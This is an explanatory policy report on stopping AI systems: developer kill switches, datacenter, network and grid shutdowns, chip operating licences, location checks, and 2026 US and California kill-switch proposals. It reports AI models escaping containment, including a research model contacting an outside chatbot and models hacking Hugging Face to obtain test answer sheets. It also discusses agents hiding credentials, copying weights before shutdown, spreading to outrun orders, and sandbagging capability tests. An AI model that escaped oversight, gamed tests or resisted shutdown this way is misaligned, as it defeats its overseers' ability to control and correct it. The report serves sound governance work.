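Detection and human judgement can take much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). Even when everything works, people may need time to decide. Axios reported that month that OpenAI's responders must pause a suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

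Companies that use other developers' models can buy similar tools. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that stops a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. It would help little in the Brown scenario, where the agent has created credentials that nobody knows about.

### The operator shuts down the building

The operator of a datacenter has the most complete control over it. The operator's staff can instruct the servers to save their work and shut down, then open the breakers that feed the server halls. They can also stop the batteries and generators from taking over. Cutting the cooling would stop the chips too, since processors slow down and then shut off when they overheat, but the heat could damage equipment and the operator has little reason to prefer this method.

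In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI considered shutdowns of this kind "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI system remains inside datacenters. They also rated how ready various controls are. They saw no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting computing at the datacenter level, for example by disconnecting chips or limiting the connections between them. They gave their lowest rating to controls that depend on special features inside the chip or on software alone.

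An operator who has prepared could probably shut down a site in minutes, but without preparation it might take hours to find the right people and work out a safe shutdown sequence. A sudden stop loses any training progress made since the last saved copy. If the developer saves every hour and the run uses 50,000 chips, up to 50,000 chip-hours are wasted, which is a nuisance to the developer but small compared with a run lasting months.

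The harm from a shutdown depends heavily on who else uses the building. At a campus with a single tenant, the owner bears most of the loss, although millions of people may also lose access to an AI service. In a colocation building, other tenants lose the use of their servers even though they have no connection to the AI system. Sometimes a narrower measure is enough. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that if a criminal is misusing a public AI service, the provider may only have to block an internet address or an account. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and coordination between the companies that control them.

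An operator may also refuse to shut the datacenter down, because it has contracts with its tenants and may worry more about being sued than about a danger it can't see. A court order could settle the matter, but only after a delay. In the Brown scenario, the agent may have deceived the operator or broken into the systems that would carry out the order. A practical facility switch would therefore need a manual control that works without the building's computer network, and staff who have practised using it.

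### Carriers cut the network

Cutting a datacenter's outside connections stops an AI system there from reaching its users or victims and stops anyone from sending the weights elsewhere. This requires action by transit providers (which carry traffic between networks), internet exchanges (where networks swap traffic) and the building's operator. A large site usually has several connections so that a severed cable will not take it offline. All of them must be cut, which means reaching several private companies quickly. Colgan and colleagues found the legal powers for compelling those companies ill-suited, untested or both.

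Once the authorities have reached every carrier, a network cut can be quick. Every service in the building then becomes unreachable over the internet, including those unrelated to AI, but the computers stay on. That makes a network cut easier to reverse than a loss of power, and leaves the machines' memory intact for investigators.

Cutting a datacenter's internet connection does not stop training at a single site if the training data is already there. The chips exchange huge amounts of data, but they do so inside the site. OpenAI now trains its models in environments with no internet connection and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the network, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A carrier that cut off such a site would mostly inconvenience its staff. A training run spread over several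 datacenters is an exception because it depends on the links between them.

A network cut matters most in the minutes before a shutdown. If the weights fill one terabyte and the site has a spare connection of 10 gigabits per second, sending them to another country takes about 13 minutes. If officials announce that they will cut the power in an hour, a determined developer, or an agent with access to its own weights, has time to send four copies. Officials should therefore order the carriers to cut the network before giving any warning about the power.

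### The utility cuts the grid

A utility can disconnect a large customer from the grid in seconds once it decides to. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from Virginia to Illinois, plans to cut off datacenters of 50 megawatts or more during power shortages from June 2027, according to ZURB, a design company. It will pay them and usually give between 30 minutes' and a few days' notice. But US electricity law has essentially no provision for urgently disconnecting a datacenter because of what its computers are doing, as Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains, and by the time a court ordered it, an AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

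Datacenters are also built to survive a power cut. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept datacenters running after they lost their grid connection. Backup power is the most straightforward of the five failure modes they identify, which also include the difficulty of finding which building the agent is in and legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that cutting the grid is at best a weak last resort.

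During outages in Northern Virginia, dozens of datacenters have switched to backup power at once, and some have run on it for days. In July 2024, equipment on a transmission line failed and 60 datacenters drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup generators at the same moment, according to Quartz (2026), citing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environmental agency, reports that datacenters in Loudoun County used backup power for several days in late June and early July 2025 after a fire disabled the substation that served them.

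The US government has relied on datacenters' ability to run without grid power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told datacenters on the East Coast to leave the grid and keep running on their own generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Backup power can keep a datacenter running after a grid cut, as this example with invented but realistic numbers shows. A datacenter draws 100 megawatts, has batteries that last five minutes at full load, and keeps enough diesel for 48 hours. The utility disconnects it at noon on Monday. The batteries take over at once, so the servers keep running. Within a minute the generators are supplying power and the batteries begin to recharge. Without further diesel deliveries, the site stops at about noon on Wednesday.

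The operator can stretch the fuel. The diesel is enough for 100 × 48 = 4,800 megawatt-hours of electricity, and it lasts as long as that total divided by the power the site draws:

| What the operator keeps running | Power drawn | Time until the fuel runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 MW | 2 days |
| Half the site | 50 MW | 4 days |
| Only the most important tenth | 10 MW | 20 days |

An operator that wants to protect one AI system would switch off everything else first. In this example, a grid cut would therefore interrupt service to uninvolved customers on the first day, while the targeted system would keep running for almost three weeks, or longer with fuel deliveries. At full load the generators burn about 27,000 litres an hour, close to the capacity of a large tanker truck, so police could end full operation fairly easily by blocking the road. At a tenth of that load, two or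 three trucks a day would be enough to keep the generators running.

The power draw of AI chips rises and falls sharply as they work, and this is wearing out some batteries, generators and cooling units sooner than their designers intended, according to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). A utility that cut the power might find that half the backup generators fail to start, but it could hardly count on this.

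The more important trend, however, is that developers who can't get enough grid power quickly are building their own power stations. On-site generation is becoming a permanent supply, according to *Power First* (Vincent, 2026), which reported from an industry conference. Dozens of gas turbines power the expansion of SpaceXAI's Colossus datacenters in Memphis, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney). Cutting such a site's grid connection may accomplish nothing, and if its gas comes by pipeline, there is no fuel tank to run out, so someone would have to close the pipeline as well.

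Cutting a datacenter's grid power can also harm people outside it. When a large load vanishes, power stations are suddenly producing more electricity than people are using, and the grid operator must restore the balance before equipment trips and the disruption spreads. In July 2024, PJM and the local utility, Dominion, had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts after 60 datacenters disconnected from the grid at once. Colossus 2 alone can draw almost as much power as those 60 datacenters together. A government that wanted to stop several of the largest grid-supplied sites at once would have to do it in stages or warn the grid operator first.

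### Why training is easier to stop than copies

All four methods act on a particular building or on jobs that a developer controls, so they work better against training than against a finished model. By a rough estimate, training needs more computing than running a finished model does.

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic for training at six operations per weight for every token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. Take an imaginary model with 500 billion weights and a training text of 20 trillion tokens. Training it requires

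6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

An answer of 1,000 tokens requires

2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 1,000 = 10¹⁵ operations.

The training run takes as much computation as generating 60 billion answers. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 50,000 chips need about five weeks. To run the model afterwards, the owner only needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. At one byte per weight, they take up 500 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single server with eight chips is enough. That server would fit in almost any datacenter and in many office basements.

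Shutdown orders are also more likely to stop a training run on one campus than a finished model running at many sites. If an order to shut down a site works 95% of the time, the training run has a 95% chance of being stopped. If copies of the finished model are running at 20 sites, and the orders succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, assuming the authorities know about every site. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

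Barnett and colleagues had this problem in mind when they drew up a list of four emergency measures, of which shutting down hardware is only one:

- Investigators would have to find the machines on which a rogue AI is running, for instance by tracing its internet address. This could be easy if it has reached only a few datacenters, and effectively impossible if many copies are running on home computers.
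- Companies would try to stop it spreading. Cloud providers, banks and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, and security teams could fix weaknesses in advance. Publicity campaigns could urge people not to help it.
- Authorities would then shut down the hardware. For systems that have spread beyond datacenters, the authors suggest research into switching off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics across a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and pervasive cyberweapons. They do not know whether any of these would work.
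- Stock markets, power grids and supply chains should have their own circuit breakers, so that a failure caused by AI in one of them does not cascade.

The first two have to happen early, while there are few copies. The drastic options in the third would do damage on the scale of a war or a natural disaster, so they are a poor substitute for using a switch before training ends.

A facility switch keeps some of its value after training ends. One server can run a copy of the model, but an intelligence recursion would take a great deal of hardware, most of it in large datacenters. Shutting those down would leave the developer able to use the model on a small scale but far less able to extend its lead.

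### Which of these could deter another state

Judged by whether a foreign government would believe in them, the methods come out in a different order.

A halt ordered by the developer is the fastest and most precise option, but probably the least useful as a deterrent. A rival government can't see it work, and the developer can quietly restart the job. It also leaves the decision to the organisation the rival wants to restrain. The failure in September became public within a week, so foreign governments have some reason to doubt even a well-meant promise to stop.

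Cutting a datacenter's network connections would not disrupt an ordinary training run. It could still punish the developer, which would lose customers and revenue, but a government that values the project more than the revenue can accept that loss.

Cutting grid power looks more promising for deterrence than for an emergency, because two days of diesel hardly help a developer whose training run has months to go. If whoever controls the switch can also stop the fuel trucks, the run will end, and the developer knows it. This is less useful against sites with their own gas turbines. A growing number of sites have their power plant on the premises, so a rival who followed Hendrycks's suggestion to disable only the power plant would have to attack the site itself.

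That leaves shutting down the whole facility, including its backup power, as the best of the four options. It stops training for as long as the power stays off. Outsiders can also partly verify the shutdown, because a datacenter that draws 100 megawatts gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, and its cooling equipment is visible from above. A government could show a rival that the switch works by using it in a drill and letting the rival watch the site cool down. The drill would not prove that the government would use the switch when it mattered, or that it had no other datacenters.

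At present, an employee of the operator would carry out the shutdown, under the law of the country where the datacenter stands. The host government could use the threat of a shutdown to deter its own companies from a forbidden project. It could also offer to stop a project at home to calm a nervous rival, but the rival would have reason to doubt a US offer because, according to the Brown paper, US officials could not lawfully cut a datacenter's power quickly even if they wanted to. This kind of shutdown does not threaten a foreign government's project, because that government can tell the operator not to carry it out. Deterring another state requires a way to stop the computing that does not depend on anyone inside the building, which is why chips that require permission from abroad are attractive.

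## Chips that stop working without permission

An operating licence puts the switch inside the chip. An outside authority controls it by renewing the licence or letting it expire.

The original proposal, in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), was to build a security module into every high-performance AI chip for datacenters. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had a current licence and up-to-date firmware, the basic software that controls hardware. CNAS compared the licence to the keys that unlock commercial software.

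### How a licence works

The authority has a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign licences. The chip holds a matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but can't produce one. James Petrie, a specialist in the security of AI chips, worked out a minimal design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). It would run on some existing chips after a firmware update:

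1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the authority, by email if necessary.
2. The authority decides whether this owner may use the chip. If so, it signs a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance, for example 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in about a week.
3. The chip checks the signature and the identification number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, so the owner can't use a licence twice.
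4. The chip records the licence as used and works normally while it counts down the allowance.
5. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another valid licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from RAND in which an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Training that normally takes a month would then take more than eight years, so for a large project this is almost as effective as a complete stop.

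*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the owner could bring the licence to the chip on a storage device, so the method also works in datacenters with no outside network.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Two years later, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and classed off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Some of the parts exist. Intel sells a commercial scheme for unlocking processor features, and Nvidia's H100 already checks that its firmware is genuine before starting up. But engineers designed these features for ordinary commercial use, and CNAS warned that they would need hardening before anyone relied on them against an owner determined to get around them.

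### Letting a licence lapse or sending a stop command

A supplier could instead build chips that keep working until they receive a stop command. The command could take effect in seconds, but an owner who expected it could block it by unplugging the network cable. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie chooses a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal fails to arrive, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. If an owner cuts the connection between chips with this switch and their licensing service, the license can't be renewed and the chips stop working when it expires.

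The two designs also differ in that a dangerous project continues if a stop command gets lost, whereas a harmless project stops if a licence gets lost, as it would if OpenAI's Control Room broke down. A third party could therefore attack the licensing service to halt chips that neither the owner nor the authority wanted to halt. Petrie proposes making licences valid for days, which leaves time to restore contact by satellite or carry the licences in by hand.

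Expiring licences may also make a shutdown threat easier to believe, because officials would only have to stop renewing them rather than send a stop command to another country's datacenter. Renewals for so many chips would be automatic, however, which reduces this advantage. Someone would still have to order the system to exclude a particular customer, and that customer would know whom to blame.

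### How long a licence should last

The length of the licence determines how much work a developer can do after the authority has decided to stop it. Take a datacenter with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A 30-day licence lasts about 2.6 million seconds, in which the datacenter's chips can perform about 10²⁶ operations before they stop. That is enough for a frontier training run. The imaginary model in the previous section needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which this datacenter could finish in under 18 days.

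| Licence period | Operations before it runs out | Share of the imaginary training run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | All of it, with 12 days to spare |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.2% |

Refusing to renew a month-long licence denies the developer very little. If the refusal comes at a random moment, the chips can run for another two weeks on average, but a developer who expects a refusal can start the run just after a renewal and have nearly the full month. Owners might also stockpile licences. A chip with a fresh 30-day licence and three spares can run for four months. Petrie suggested in 2024 that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. In the 2025 design, each licence is tied to a random number that the chip has just generated, and the chip's allowance returns to zero whenever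 it loses power, so a licence saved from before a restart will not work.

A one-hour licence solves this problem but makes chips vulnerable to outages in the licensing service. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours came all at once, the licences would expire and every chip that depended on the service would stop for about eight hours, including those of customers under no suspicion.

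Early renewal protects against faults, but it also delays the effect of a refusal. Suppose that licences last seven days and the chips renew them daily. The chips then have at least six days left when a fault begins, so a nine-hour fault does no harm. But a developer whom the authority refuses also has six or seven days left. Longer licences would extend both periods, because the chip receives no new licence in either case and cannot tell a refusal from a fault.

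For deterrence, a licence that lasts a few days is a reasonable compromise. A developer with months of training ahead gains little from another week, although the week would matter much more if AI systems were already rapidly improving their successors. The authority could issue long licences in calm times and short ones in a crisis, but each chip would switch to a short licence only when its current one ran out. Chips could also obey a stop command, and if the owner blocked it, they would still stop when their licences expired.

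### Where the chip is

Before renewing a chip's licence, the authority may want to know whether the chip is still in the country it was sold to. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is unsuitable because an owner can fake the signals and datacenter walls often block them. The usual proposal is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message.

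A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between server and chip. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. Each server's measurement gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap. A slow reply reveals little about the chip's location, because the network may have been busy. An owner can make a chip appear farther away than it is but can't make it appear closer, unless someone extracts the key and puts it in another device.

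*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which the timings for a rented GPU were consistent with its true site and ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world. The other two remained possible, so the method can often identify the region but not the building.

Location verification is also cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the cost of setting up a system and running it for several years at under $1 million. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the institute has also estimated that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is still very little compared with the price of the chips.

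Location checks have gone further in practice than operating licences. Nvidia had built a location check by December 2025, as an optional software update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers, to use the tool, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs. The tool has no remote disabling feature, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip tracking, would not require one either, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

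*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates delay-based location checks as highly effective and not invasive, but notes that such verification only detects violations. Someone still has to investigate and act. Making licence renewal depend on the location check would automate enforcement, because a chip in the wrong place would not have its licence renewed.

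Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), engineers at Texas A&M University, simulated such a system in *5G CATS*. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package so that the owner's computers and software can't interfere with the location measurement. By contrast, a datacenter operator can disable or remove Nvidia's tool. Each time the chip passes a location check, it receives a short "execution lease". It halts when the lease runs out and resumes after the next successful check.

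The main difficulty is that honest replies vary in speed, and the authority has to accept the slow ones. Each millisecond of tolerance lets a smuggler relay the signal about 100 kilometres by fibre. On ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off was 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 3,900 kilometres. A low-delay version of 5G reduced the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres.

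Even with that tolerance, a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong fails about one check in a thousand. In an earlier design, a failed check erased the chip's key, which would eventually have disabled such chips. With leases, a failed check stops a chip for at most one lease period, and the authority investigates only chips that fail nine or more of their last 1,000 checks. But in a datacenter with 100,000 chips, about 100 would fail each round. If each lease lasted only until the next check, a training run that needed all the chips to work in step would keep stalling. If failures were independent, a lease that covered three checks would nearly eliminate the problem, because a chip would stop only after failing three times in a row.

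The simulation had only one device in each radio cell. It also assumed that nobody could tamper with the chip's package, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice.

### Rules enforced inside the chip

Letting an operating licence expire stops harmless work along with a dangerous training run, just as cutting a datacenter's power does. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a more ambitious proposal, in which the chip enforces rules about the work it runs.

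*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect and encrypt them and sign statements about them.

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processors in a datacenter count the operations that go into each model and exchange signed records, so the developer can't hide the total by dividing the work among many chips. When the total reaches the limit, the processors block further training. The other state receives a signed statement that the model is below the limit, but not the exact figure or any information about the model's design.

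FlexHEGs would remove the need for a referee who could look inside both sides' datacenters and keep their secrets, which rival powers would have trouble agreeing on. But states would have to trust the hardware, so Petrie and colleagues want the whole design made public for each side to examine, and the supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of everyone involved.

The rules could come from the chip's owner alone, from a group of states or from anyone in between. To keep the rules current, the processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip without it. This would be a slow off-switch, since the 100,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. But the existing rules would stay in force throughout, so a developer could not use the time for a forbidden training run. Petrie and colleagues also include "irrevocably allowed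 workloads" among the possible basic rules. If a buyer's banks and hospitals could keep using their chips whatever happened, the buyer would have some of the assurance that a deterrent needs.

How much a flexHEG could enforce depends on what its processor can measure. The processor can count operations fairly well. A flexHEG could also require a developer to test a model's abilities during training and stop if the score was too high, but developers could train the model to do badly on the test, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent that. Ansari adds that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that no published work has established how much it would slow the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules.

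### Chips already sold

Licences can only disable chips that check for them. Owners could add the check to some existing chips by installing new firmware, and Petrie proposed in 2024 that governments compel them to do so or make it a condition of buying more chips. A company that wants to keep buying chips might agree, but a state preparing a bid for dominance would keep the old firmware.

A chip with the update is secure only if its owner can't reinstall the earlier version. The H100 has some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary.

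CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop sufficiently secure hardware. Ansari, citing the same research, adds four years for enough of the world's chips to include it. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Old chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity during this time, but they might still be enough to train a dangerous model. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would account for only an eighth of the total after three years. But a government that had kept 100,000 of them could still perform 10²⁶ operations a month. If that was enough for a dangerous model when the programme began, it would still be enough three years later, and better training methods might have reduced the number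 of operations needed.

### Tampering by a state

A government that has the chips on its own soil can have its best laboratories attack the security module. Petrie's 2025 design makes this harder by replacing the single module with thousands of "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits, then repeat the work on every chip. Ten thousand blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100.

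Petrie's main concern was a secret, privately funded project that had about a billion dollars and wanted to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state openly attacking its own chips is a harder case, which Petrie calls the ambitious one. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract the secret keys used in location checks. They propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead, which worked with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

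Ansari thinks designers should aim for tamper-evident chips, on which an attack leaves a trace, rather than completely tamper-proof ones. Nuclear inspectors similarly can't physically prevent a country from diverting uranium, but they have a good chance of noticing. Tamper evidence is much easier to achieve than complete tamper-proofing, but someone has to go and look at the chips, and inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels to stand in for servers already smuggled to China.

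Tamper evidence would not deter a state that expels the inspectors, although the expulsion would itself be a warning. The lock might still deter that state. If unlocking 100,000 chips took a year, a rival would have that year to respond, and the developer would have to count the delay against the project. A method that unlocked all the chips at once, such as exploiting a firmware flaw, would remove that delay.

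### Theft of the signing key

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can sign unlimited licences without touching a chip. If someone destroys the key and every backup, all the chips that depend on it will eventually stop working permanently. Keeping more copies of the key makes it harder to lose but easier to steal.

Petrie proposes dividing the power to sign among several parties. Suppose three organisations each hold a key, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being destroyed.

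| Signatures that a licence needs | Chance that a thief can sign licences | Chance that nobody can sign licences |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 14% | 0.01% |

Requiring any two of the three organisations balances the two dangers best if they are equally serious. The figures apply only if the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all three organisations bought the same security equipment. The choice is also political, because any two holders could shut down the chips over the third's objection.

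A stolen key is also hard to replace. In the 2025 design, the manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuits, so neither the owner nor the authority can change it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. The 2024 design keeps the public key in firmware, where an update could replace it, but an owner who benefits from the theft has no reason to install the update. The manufacturer's signing key needs equal protection, because a thief could use it to approve firmware that skips the licence check.

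A state that stole the key would have good reason to keep quiet and continue requesting licences. The authority would still believe it could stop the state's datacenters, and would discover the theft only when it refused a renewal and the chips kept running.

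## What governments have asked of AI companies at home

The best-known kill-switch proposals of 2026 would require AI companies to be able to stop their systems, or datacenter operators to be able to shut down their buildings, when their home government orders it. They would not require changes to the chips. None of the proposals had become law by early December. They still matter for deterrence, because a government that offers to stop a project to calm a rival needs the power to do so.

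### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a sealed-off research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and the models hacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. The models were active on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four other services, according to an August article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

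Two days after the disclosure, Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Lieu cited the breach as a reason to act urgently. But the draft on his website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is time-stamped 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach does more to explain the attention the bill received than its contents.

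### What the House bill would require

The bill covers a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers the system to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, called the revenue threshold "very, very high" in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* and expected few companies to reach it.

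The amount of computing needed to meet the threshold would change with prices, because officials would value it at the going US rate for cloud services. The imaginary model used earlier to compare training with inference took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or about 42 million hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. If such a chip rents for $3 an hour, the training is worth $125 million and the bill applies. If the price falls to $2, the same training is worth $83 million and the bill no longer applies. The bill requires the secretary of homeland security to update the definitions every year, which would allow the department to lower the threshold as prices fell.

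Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop the system's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. While writing the rules, it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the system or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown.

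The four abilities all concern the system, and the bill requires nothing of the datacenter where it runs. The list does not mention training either. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for British businesses, notes that third-party datacenters host nearly all AI. A developer that rents its computing could probably comply by stopping its own software, much as OpenAI does with Control Room, without arranging a way to cut the power.

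An order would be possible only after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from the tools meant to monitor it or shut it down.
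- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during other structured testing.

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance, inspecting on site if necessary, and report to Congress.

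A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. For a company that earns $100 million a day from the system, a mistaken shutdown could cost $700 million before the secretary had to answer.

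Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Even the higher fine is modest for the largest companies. It comes to at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a system would lose more revenue by shutting it down completely than it would pay for refusing. The attorney general could also sue, and few companies would openly disobey a judge, but a lawsuit takes time. The German broadcaster DW observed that even if the bill passes, it will depend on private companies cooperating.

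It is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. Lawyers could dispute both points. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. It also defines a covered system by its computing cost alone, so a company that qualifies through a released product might have to be able to shut down its unreleased models too.

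Even under the broader reading, an order might have come too late, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the models were loose for only four days.

Two other kill-switch bills are before Congress: S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican. Feldgoise and colleagues list both, along with Lieu's bill and a California executive order, as recent proposals to require AI kill switches. They note that some would also let officials order the switches to be used.

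Lieu's bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, which may help the bill in the next Congress if this attempt fails.

### California and Britain

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to build a kill switch. He revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026, after the escapes of that summer, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how California could require a kill switch. The order itself required nothing of AI companies (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

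The state also appointed four outside experts. One of them, former White House official Jason Goldman, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They would also require companies to have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when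 companies refuse to contain a system themselves, and that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Congress could still restrict what California does. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on advanced AI, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, as introduced. The bill's list does not include shutdown orders, but a state that received no incident reports would have trouble knowing when to issue a shutdown order. A November outline from one of the bill's sponsors would let states keep laws that protect the public more than federal rules do.

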